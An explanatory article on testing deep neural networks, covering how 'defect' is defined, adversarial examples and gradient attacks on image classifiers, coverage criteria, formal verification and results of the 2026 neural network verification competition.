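# Testing Deep Neural Networks for Adversarial Defects with Uncertainty Measures

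## Neural networks as software, and what counts as a defect

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers fixed during training, and only a little on rules that a programmer wrote. These networks sort images, recognise speech, detect card fraud and help to drive cars. A network can score 99% on the examples its developers held back for testing and still give a wrong answer on an image that differs by only a few faint changes of shade from one it handles correctly. Software engineers would like to find these wrong answers before users do. One of their tools is an uncertainty measure, a number computed from the network's outputs that should be high where the answer is likely to be wrong. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared five such measures on four image classifiers.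 The conclusions a tester can draw from such a comparison depend on a few definitions, and the definition of a defect is the least settled of them.

### From an image to a list of scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. The network passes the list through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and hands the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

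$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 into scores of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Zhang and colleagues define a network $M$ as a function $P = M(x)$ from an input $x$ to a vector of scores, and the network's answer, $L_M(x)$, as the class with the highest score. The softmax formula does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, although the scores look like probabilities and people often read them that way.

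Developers choose the number and type of a network's layers and collect correctly labeled examples, but a training procedure sets the weights. It repeatedly adjusts every weight to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the right labels. LeNet-5, the smallest network in the study, has 268 neurons. MobileNet, the largest, has 38,904 and classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures. A tester could read all the code that runs either network and still have almost no idea which images it gets wrong.

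### Faults, failures, oracles and coverage

The usual vocabulary of testing comes from ordinary software. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes how a person makes an error, the error produces a defect (also called a "fault" or "bug"), and the defect may cause a failure when the program runs. A failure is a wrong output on a given input. Some defects cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and some never do.

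The syllabus illustrates the difference between a fault and a failure with a programmer who writes "if x = 10" instead of "if x ≤ 10". The wrong symbol is a single fault, but it can cause a failure for every number below 10. Correcting it removes all of these failures.

To notice a failure, the tester needs a test oracle, a source of correct answers to check the output against. For a payroll program, the oracle might be the tax tables. For an image classifier, it is usually a person who looks at the picture, so every check takes time and money. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019; a different Zhang), a survey of 144 papers, describes the oracle problem as especially severe for machine learning, because developers build these systems to answer questions that nobody has answered before. These systems also rarely have a written specification, such as one that states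 which arrangements of pixels make a cat. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the requirements often start as vague goals, and the rest are implicit in the training data.

Testers of ordinary programs also want to know how much of the program their tests have run. Code coverage is the share of its statements, or of its branches, that a set of tests executes. Tests with full coverage can still miss faults. For example, a division may fail only when the divisor is zero, so a test can execute the faulty line and pass. In the example above, the inputs 10 and 11 together take both branches of the "if", which is 100% branch coverage, but neither reveals the fault. Researchers have adapted coverage to networks by counting neurons instead of statements, and the results are still disputed.

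### Benign examples, adversarial examples and attacks

Zhang and colleagues call an input $x$ a benign example if the network gives it the correct label $y$, so that $L_M(x) = y$. They call $x' = x + \delta$ an adversarial example if $x$ is a benign example, $\delta$ is a minor change, and the network gives $x'$ a different label, so that $L_M(x') \neq L_M(x)$.

The second definition compares the network's answer on $x'$ with its answer on $x$, not with the correct label of $x'$. It assumes that $\delta$ is too small to change what the picture shows. That is safe for a barely visible change of brightness, but less safe for larger changes, where a person has to check what the picture now shows. The definitions also leave out ordinary mistakes, which are neither benign nor adversarial. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, one of the networks in the study (NIN)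 classified 88.2% of the test images correctly and got the other 11.8% wrong without any attack.

An attack is a procedure for finding $\delta$. The four attacks that recur in this literature all use gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to push the network's output towards a mistake.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step.
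- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats that step many times at a smaller size and keeps the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit; projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, usually begun from a random point within the limit.
- DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies, as if the boundary were flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes.
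- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that lifts the logit of a wrong class above that of the right one, by a margin that the attacker sets.

How well an uncertainty measure detects adversarial inputs can depend on when the attack stops. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and C&W with a margin of zero ends barely past the boundary. PGD, run for a set number of steps, keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and may finish with the wrong class at 0.99. The stopping point also depends on the settings, since an experimenter can make PGD stop early or give C&W a large margin. Zhang and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W using the software package Foolbox at its default settings. They describe attacks of this type as lowering the score of the right class until the answer changes, for example when the right class is at 0.49 and another is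 at 0.51. A measure of how close the top two scores are will easily detect such an input, but that success is weak evidence about an attack that continues after the label changes.

Researchers usually report how well an uncertainty measure detects failures as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC). This is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen failure as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct case, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC-ROC requires no cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain", but it does not reflect how rare failures are. If only one input in ten thousand fails, a measure with an AUC-ROC of 0.99 can still raise mostly false alarms.

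### The dispute over the word "defect"

In ordinary software, a fault is a place in the code. A neural network has no equivalent line of code, and researchers use "fault" to mean different things. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses of the term in the literature: adversarial examples, inputs that the network gets wrong or misbehaves on, coding errors by developers, and badly set hyperparameters. (A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.) The first two uses refer to failures, and the last two refer to their causes.

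*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies 375 faults specific to deep learning, based on 1,059 discussions, bug reports and code changes from GitHub and Stack Overflow and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. It points out that the code that builds a network may be free of bugs while a poor setting or an unrepresentative training set introduces the fault. One interviewee had seen accuracy shift by as much as 10% to 15% after changing the learning rate by one or two orders of magnitude. Another had loaded the data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran without an error message. A tester who relied only on public bug reports would get a skewed picture of what goes wrong, because some faults mentioned in the interviews hardly appear in written records. Too little training data came up 14 times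 in the interviews but never in the online material, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews but only once online.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure and includes model design and data quality among the possible causes. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses collections of known faults, some of which are just poor learning rates.

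A network can have a fault in this sense and still pass every test. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a fault that the researchers introduced deliberately. They collected several hundred pictures of castles and palaces and labelled each one "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, to encourage the network to rely on the weather. A network that relies on the weather instead of the building would still classify every image correctly in a test set of cloudy castles and sunlit palaces.

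Zhang and colleagues treat adversarial examples themselves as a type of defect. Many papers count every misclassified input as a separate fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a misclassification is a failure but not necessarily evidence of a bug, since no trained model can be guaranteed to be right on every input. Whether a misclassification reveals a defect depends on what the developers promised. If the specification requires the right answer every time, one wrong answer proves a defect. The ISTQB syllabus on AI testing allows for a certain rate of errors and gives 95% accuracy as a sample criterion for an image recognition system. Under that criterion a single failure breaks no requirement, and even a thousand would be acceptable in a large enough test. This rule works for accepting or rejecting a network, but it would pass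 a driving system whose errors all involved pedestrians, and it gives little help in deciding what to repair.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, take a middle position. They argue that a misclassification does imply a fault, but that counting misclassifications is misleading because many share the same fault. They instead estimate the number of faults by grouping failures. A second network, already trained on ImageNet, turns each misclassified image into 512 numbers that describe its visual content. The researchers add the true class and the wrongly predicted class, compress the result, and use a clustering algorithm to find dense groups, each of which counts as one fault. For a version of LeNet-5 on MNIST, 8,055 failures on training images and 1,215 on test images yielded 85 groups.

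Which network looks worse can depend on whether failures or groups of failures are counted. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ResNet20 had 3,575 failures across training and test images, in 177 groups, and a 12-layer network had 2,880 failures in 187 groups. ResNet20 is worse by failures but slightly better by groups, though a different setting of the clustering algorithm might well erase so small a gap. It is harder to establish whether a group has a single cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked by adding 85% of a group's images to the training data, retraining, and testing the new network on the remaining 15%. But training on some images would probably improve results on similar ones whatever had caused the original mistakes, so an improvement is better evidence that the images are alike than that their failures share a cause. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on detecting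 faults with models that process both images and text, nonetheless adopts the grouping and calls it highly misleading to compare test selection methods by failure rates.

If a test report counts each adversarial example as a defect, the total reflects how many attacks the tester ran. Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks on 9,000 benign images for each of their four networks, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples per network. LeNet-5, with 99.0% accuracy, therefore had the same total as ResNet-20, with 86.9%. The examples do establish that failures exist close to inputs the network handles correctly, and that an attacker with access to its gradients can find them, which matters a good deal for security. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will encounter a failure. Kim and colleagues add that tests made only of adversarial examples can miss failures on ordinary or borderline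 inputs that no attack would generate, and that these failures matter at least as much for functional testing.

If a tester draws inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, the share that the network misclassifies estimates the chance of failure on the next input. If the tester instead picks inputs the network seems uncertain about, they will probably find more failures for the same labelling effort, but the share misclassified no longer estimates that chance unless they correct for how they chose the inputs.

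Testers can also judge a failure by whether it helps them repair the model. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) argues that it is a mistake to apply the software definition of a bug directly to models, and redefines testing as revealing or engineering bugs that could help to improve the model. Networks differ most from the program with the wrong symbol in how they are repaired. A developer who finds the mislabelled castles, or a learning rate set too high, corrects the error and trains the network again. This produces new weights, which may fail on images that the old network got right, and the earlier tests covered only the old network.

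## Theoretical reasons why neural networks are hard to test

Software engineers commonly give five reasons why neural networks are hard to test: the missing specification, the way a network's code runs, the number of possible inputs, the gaps between tested inputs, and the need to test again after retraining. All five also apply to some ordinary programs, but a tester can usually read an ordinary program's code and work out which untested inputs it will treat like a tested one. Much of the difficulty of testing networks arises because this is rarely possible with them.

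### The missing specification

Elaine Weyuker described the oracle problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), long before deep learning. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if its outputs are too difficult to check in practice. One of her examples is a program written to find an unknown answer.

Image classifiers fit this definition only partly. A written rule about which pixels make a cat would fail, because moving the cat one pixel to the left changes nearly every number in the input, but the picture still shows the same cat. Developers therefore usually state their requirements as an expected accuracy. *Secure Deep Learning Engineering*, a survey of 223 papers, contrasts this with the rule-based requirements of traditional software. An accuracy figure can't be used to judge a single output, but a person looking at the picture can judge it, so an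 oracle exists. However, this oracle is slow. At five seconds a picture, one person needs about 14 hours to label 10,000 pictures.

Other networks fit Weyuker's definition better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Testers learn the correct answer only when the part fails, and they never learn it if a mechanic replaces the part early on the network's advice.

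Some networks do have a partial written specification. The prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks to advise whether to turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several requirements for these networks, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. A tester can check that requirement without labelling anything. The strength of the oracle argument therefore depends on the task, and for everyday pictures it rests mainly on the effort of labelling.

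### One test can run every line

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, argue that testers cannot apply code coverage to networks, because a network has no explicit control flow. A very small network shows what they mean. Katz and colleagues use one with a single input, two hidden units and a single output. Both units apply the rectified linear function (ReLU), which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As code, the network is three lines long:

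```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The output `y` always equals `x`. Suppose training had left the wrong sign on the last weight, so that the third line computes `h1 + h2`. If a tester tries `x = 3`, the network correctly returns 3 and all three lines run. This one passing test gives 100% code coverage, yet the network is wrong on every negative number. The same problem arises in a classifier with millions of weights, because its program performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every picture. The weights are usually in a separate data file, which a coverage tool does not examine.

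This argument has a gap, because `max` implicitly chooses between two cases. If a programmer wrote it as an `if` statement, the coverage tool would have branches to count. Full branch coverage would then require a test with a negative `x`, which would expose the wrong sign. Neuron coverage is based on a similar idea, but Sekhon and Fleming could reach 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with just two images. Code coverage still works as usual for the program around the network, such as the code that loads and resizes images.

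### The number of possible inputs

Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has 256 possible values. The number of different images is

$$256^{784} \approx 10^{1888}$$

so nobody will ever test them all. As it stands this is a weak argument. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and nobody considers it especially hard to test. A tester reads the code, sees that it treats nearly all pairs of numbers alike, and tries a few ordinary pairs and a few extreme ones. Besides, almost all of the $10^{1888}$ images look like static on a television screen, and no user will submit them.

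Grouping a network's inputs in the same way would help testers a lot. A ReLU network's inputs can be grouped naturally by activation pattern, meaning which units are on (passing a positive number) and which are off (returning 0). All inputs with the same pattern share one formula for the logits, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Unfortunately, $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns. For the 300 ReLU units in each ACAS Xu network, that limit is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

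That figure is an upper limit, and real networks can fall far short of it. The two-unit network has four conceivable patterns, but no input turns both units on. ACAS Xu has only five inputs and arranges its units in six layers of 50. The 50 units of the first layer act like 50 flat cuts through a five-dimensional space, which can divide it into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece into at most that many again. Ignoring the boundaries between pieces, the limit is

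$$\left(\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{50}{i}\right)^{6} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{38}$$

This is a tiny fraction of $2^{300}$, but still far too many pieces for a tester to visit. The correction helps even less with images, because with 784 inputs the first few hundred units can in principle take every combination of states.

There are too many possible inputs, and too many patterns, to test them all. This does not rule out random sampling, because the number of tests needed to estimate a failure rate does not depend on the number of possible inputs, just as the size of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country.

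### From a tested input to its neighbours

An ordinary program can also pass at one value and fail at the next. The earlier program with the faulty "if x = 10", for example, passes at 10 and fails at 9. Testers know that such changes tend to occur at limits stated in the code or the specification, so they test on either side of those limits. A network's boundaries between classes are not stated in its code or its specification.

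The logits themselves do not jump. They change gradually as the pixels change, and the label switches when one logit overtakes another. What makes images troublesome is the number of pixels. Suppose that the correct class leads by 1, that this lead depends on 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and that each value has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 (about five of the 256 grey levels), each in the harmful direction, reduces the lead by

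$$784 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 \approx 1.57$$

which is enough to change the label. If the tester instead shifts each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random, the effects mostly cancel. The typical change in the lead is then $0.1 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{784}$, or about 0.06, and a random shift that reverses a lead of 1 will practically never turn up.

Although a real network is not a single weighted sum, the example suggests that a passing test can be decent evidence about typical nearby inputs and almost no evidence about the worst one. This qualifies the usual claim that a passing test reveals little about nearby inputs. If a tester adds random noise to a picture a thousand times and the label never changes, that is evidence that the network tolerates such noise, but an attacker may still find a failure within the same distance.

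In principle, a single test can show that a network gives the same label to every input near the tested one. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by $m$ at the tested image, and this lead cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the label stays the same everywhere within a distance of $m/L$. However, a good value for $L$ is hard to find. A simple method is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, but the result is usually far too high, because the layers rarely all stretch the same small change by their maximum. The guaranteed neighbourhood is then too small to be useful.

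### Retraining and old test results

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers, warns that "Changing Anything Changes Everything" because a change to one input signal, setting or selection of data can alter how a model uses all the rest. A programmer who corrects "if x = 10" can trace which parts of the program use the result and concentrate on testing those. A developer can't narrow down the testing this way after adding 100 previously mislabelled castle images to the training set with correct labels, because retraining changes practically every weight.

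Retraining does not always change every answer. If the developer trains the faulty two-unit network on the input −3, the first unit is off, so only the weights around the second unit change and the answers for positive numbers stay the same. In larger networks, different inputs seldom use separate units. Sekhon and Fleming observed that most test images activated all the neurons in LeNet-1, so a correction for one image changes weights around units that most other images also use.

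Overall accuracy may conceal the effect of retraining. If a network classifies 99% of 10,000 test images correctly both before and after retraining, it fails on 100 images each time. The failures after retraining could be the same 100 images as before, or 100 others that the network used to classify correctly.

When a new version of a network replaces the old one, the old test results no longer apply. The pictures and their labels remain valid, so the developer can rerun the whole set without paying anyone to label it again, though this takes some computing time. Tests chosen specifically for the old network lose more of their value. An adversarial example exploits particular weights and may have no effect on the new ones, and the new network may be confident about an image on which the old one was uncertain. The same applies when a developer compresses a network to fit on a phone, a step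 that *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* lists as a possible source of defects.

### Metamorphic relations and second opinions

Metamorphic testing, proposed by T.Y. Chen in 1998, is a partial remedy for the oracle problem. It checks a relation between several outputs instead of checking one output against the right answer. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but does know that it equals the sine of π − 1.234. If a program's results for the two differ by more than rounding error, the program contains a fault.

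For an image classifier, a typical relation is that slightly brightening a picture should not change its label. Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial example using a relation of this kind, applied to pictures whose labels they already knew. Without labels, a violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a person still has to find out which. Relations can also involve order. Ladner and colleagues include networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return, and require that a larger input never gives a smaller estimate.

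A network can satisfy such relations and still be useless. For example, a network that answers "7" to every picture passes every test that requires the label to stay the same. The tester must also choose relations that are true. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change the label of a cat, but it turns a 6 into a 9. For smaller rotations, a human oracle is again needed to decide where the relation stops holding.

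Differential testing compares the network with others built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of failure. Weyuker suggested this earlier for ordinary programs, calling it a "pseudo-oracle". If two networks are each 99% accurate and fail independently, both fail on only one picture in 10,000, so comparing them would reveal almost every failure. But networks trained on similar pictures tend to fail on the same ones. When Sekhon and Fleming tried the method, it accepted wrong answers on which all the networks agreed and flagged correct answers, presumably because one of the other networks was wrong. They add that many tasks lack several accurate networks to compare, and that the same experts may have built all of them and repeated their errors.

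### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification replaces a sample of inputs with a mathematical proof about all inputs in a region. The usual property is local robustness. For a chosen image $x_0$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$L_M(x') = L_M(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every position } i$$

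The guarantee is much stronger than any set of tests near $x_0$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If each can change by at most one step out of 255, the region contains up to $3^{3072}$ pictures, about $10^{1466}$. One proof covers them all, including the ones an attacker would look for.

The proof is also narrow, because it covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. Another picture of the same cat needs its own proof. The proof allows for small independent changes to the pixel values, so it usually gives no assurance if the cat turns its head. It establishes only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong. When a network has few inputs, verifiers can sometimes prove a property for every situation that the system might meet. For example, some networks in the 2026 competition describe control systems with two to six state variables, and the verifier has to cover the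 entire bounded range of states.

Most verifiers start by calculating bounds. For the faulty two-unit network, with `y = h1 + h2`, a verifier might try to prove that `y` stays below 1.5 whenever `x` lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units being on at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. The second unit is off when `x` is at least 0, and the first is off when `x` is at most 0, so `y` is at most 1 in both cases and the property holds.

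Splitting each of $n$ units into an on case and an off case can produce $2^n$ cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, which postpones these splits. Reluplex first ignores the on-off behaviour and solves the remaining linear problem. The bounds it finds along the way often rule out one of a unit's two states, so that unit doesn't need to be split. This was enough to handle the 300 units of ACAS Xu, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

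### Must verification take exponential time?

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Here the solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, or proved that none exists. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

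NP-completeness alone does not imply that a verifier must take exponential time in the worst case. That conclusion needs a further assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how the hypothesis would carry over to networks. It turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with $m + 2n$ hidden units, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT fast.

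In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, its running time grows roughly as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

which is eventually smaller than $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$. This removes the usual reason for thinking that verification must take exponential time. Fortnow points out that the consequences of the hypothesis could still be true, so for verification the question is open.

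The discovery has not produced a faster verifier. According to Fortnow, the algorithm applies only to 3-SAT and its close relatives, because translating other NP problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables. A formula for a network would have to represent the arithmetic on every weight, so it would probably have far more variables than the network has units. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm does only an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

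### The networks that verifiers can handle

The annual competition is a better guide to what is feasible than the theory. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The best tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the most successful tool on each of five benchmarks.

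| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
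| Image classifiers for 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

ACAS Xu can now be verified much faster than before. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are much larger than the classifiers but have only five inputs. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems involve changing only a single pixel.

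The percentages count a counterexample as a settled problem, and the organisers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the pictures that a simple method could already verify, so the percentages don't measure how many pictures a network handles safely. Certified accuracy is more useful to a tester. It is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to be easy to verify. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per value. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had an accuracy of only about 57% and a certified accuracy of about 35%. The NIN network in Zhang and colleagues' study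 reached 88.2% accuracy without such training, so a developer who wants proofs may have to accept more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder still. The two image transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method for certifying that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next word, or piece of a word, under very small changes to the numbers that represent its input. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. A less cautious setting certified 54%, but some of its certificates were wrong. The researchers enlarged a safety factor until no wrong certificates remained in their samples, so the result is weaker than a strict proof.

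Verifiers, like other programs, have faults. In the main track of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers created over two months with the AI system Claude Code, came second and gave none. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs with limited precision, so an input very close to a boundary can get one label in the proof and another on the machine. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Even a checked proof applies to only one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the network has to run the verifier again.

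## Experiments on neuron coverage

The faulty two-unit network passes the test `x = 3` because its second unit outputs 0, so the wrong sign on that unit's weight has no effect. A tester required to make each unit output a positive number at least once would have to try a negative `x` and would find the fault. Neuron coverage applies this requirement to networks of any size.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed the measure after finding that, in most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Let $\phi(x, n)$ be the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. For a set of tests $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

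$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \phi(x, n) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. Few photographs strongly activate both its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron, so ordinary testing would probably miss that the network classifies a clown as a car. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so an ordinary face and a red car would together cover both neurons, and the tester could reach full coverage without trying a clown.

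DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, changes an input step by step both to activate new neurons and to make several networks for the same task disagree. It found thousands of wrong behaviours in 15 networks. Because the search aimed directly at disagreement, this success does not by itself show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues also say that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

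### Finer criteria, and a worked example

Neuron coverage treats an output just above the threshold like an extreme one. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. Four of their criteria recur in later experiments:

- *k*-multisection neuron coverage: divide each neuron's range into *k* equal sections, and take the share of all these sections that the tests reach.
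- Neuron boundary coverage: each neuron has two regions outside its range, one below and one above. Take the share of these regions that the tests reach.
- Strong neuron activation coverage: the share of neurons that exceed their highest training output in at least one test.
- Top-*k* neuron coverage: the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer in at least one test, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines it.

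Suppose a layer has three neurons and a tester tries three inputs.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in training | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Input 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, neurons A and B count as active and C does not, so neuron coverage is 2/3, or 67%. Input 1 alone activates both A and B, so the other two inputs do not increase coverage.

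For *k*-multisection coverage with *k* = 4, each section is one unit wide. Neuron A reaches its first and fourth sections (4.6 lies outside the range and doesn't count). B reaches its third and first, and C only its first. The score is

$$\frac{2 + 2 + 1}{4 \times 3} = \frac{5}{12} \approx 42\%$$

Here inputs 2 and 3 each add one section. Neither calculation uses the correct labels, so the tester can measure coverage without an oracle, but the scores would be the same if the network had classified all three inputs wrongly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether coverage is related to failures.

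### A few inputs can activate nearly every neuron

Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sun, Huang and Kroening, in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% neuron coverage. In Sekhon and Fleming's own work on LeNet-1, two inputs activated every neuron, but they still found many inputs afterwards that exposed wrong behaviour.

How quickly coverage rises depends on the network and the threshold. Sekhon and Fleming found that ten random inputs gave an average coverage of only 30.5% across three small digit classifiers. But once a set of 25 images reaches full coverage, a set of 10,000 can't score any higher. In ordinary software, the best argument for measuring coverage is probably that low coverage is a warning, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. Similarly, if a ReLU unit outputs 0 in every test, the weights leading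 out of it have had no influence on any result. The warning is sound, but it is of little use if a couple of dozen ordinary pictures are enough to bring coverage to 100%.

Stricter criteria take more tests to satisfy. Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC, a rule for safety-critical software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sekhon and Fleming measured which on-off combinations the tests produced in groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. Ten random inputs covered 8.9% of these combinations, and 550 inputs from a guided search covered 31%. Many more proposals followed. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) includes criteria for paths through several layers and for the neurons most critical to a class. Testers still need a reason to think that the extra tests required by a stricter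 criterion find failures.

### Adversarial examples compared with harmless noise

Ma and colleagues generated adversarial examples with four attacks and compared them with the original test images. Their coverage criteria captured the difference, and they concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of detecting defects.

The network misclassifies adversarial examples, but they are also new and slightly odd compared with the test images. Any odd input might push neurons into unfamiliar ranges, so to separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs altered inputs that cause no errors.

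Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, made this comparison for seven criteria on five transformer language models, from families such as BERT and GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors gave only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. They conclude that most of the extra coverage comes from the novelty of the inputs. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial examples only slightly (by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction).

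### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each, which gave 100 networks in all. For every network, they measured the coverage achieved by the standard test images and estimated robustness using the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score. The Lipschitz constant, calculated from the layers' stretching factors, is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The CLEVER score estimates a distance within which no change to an image alters its label.

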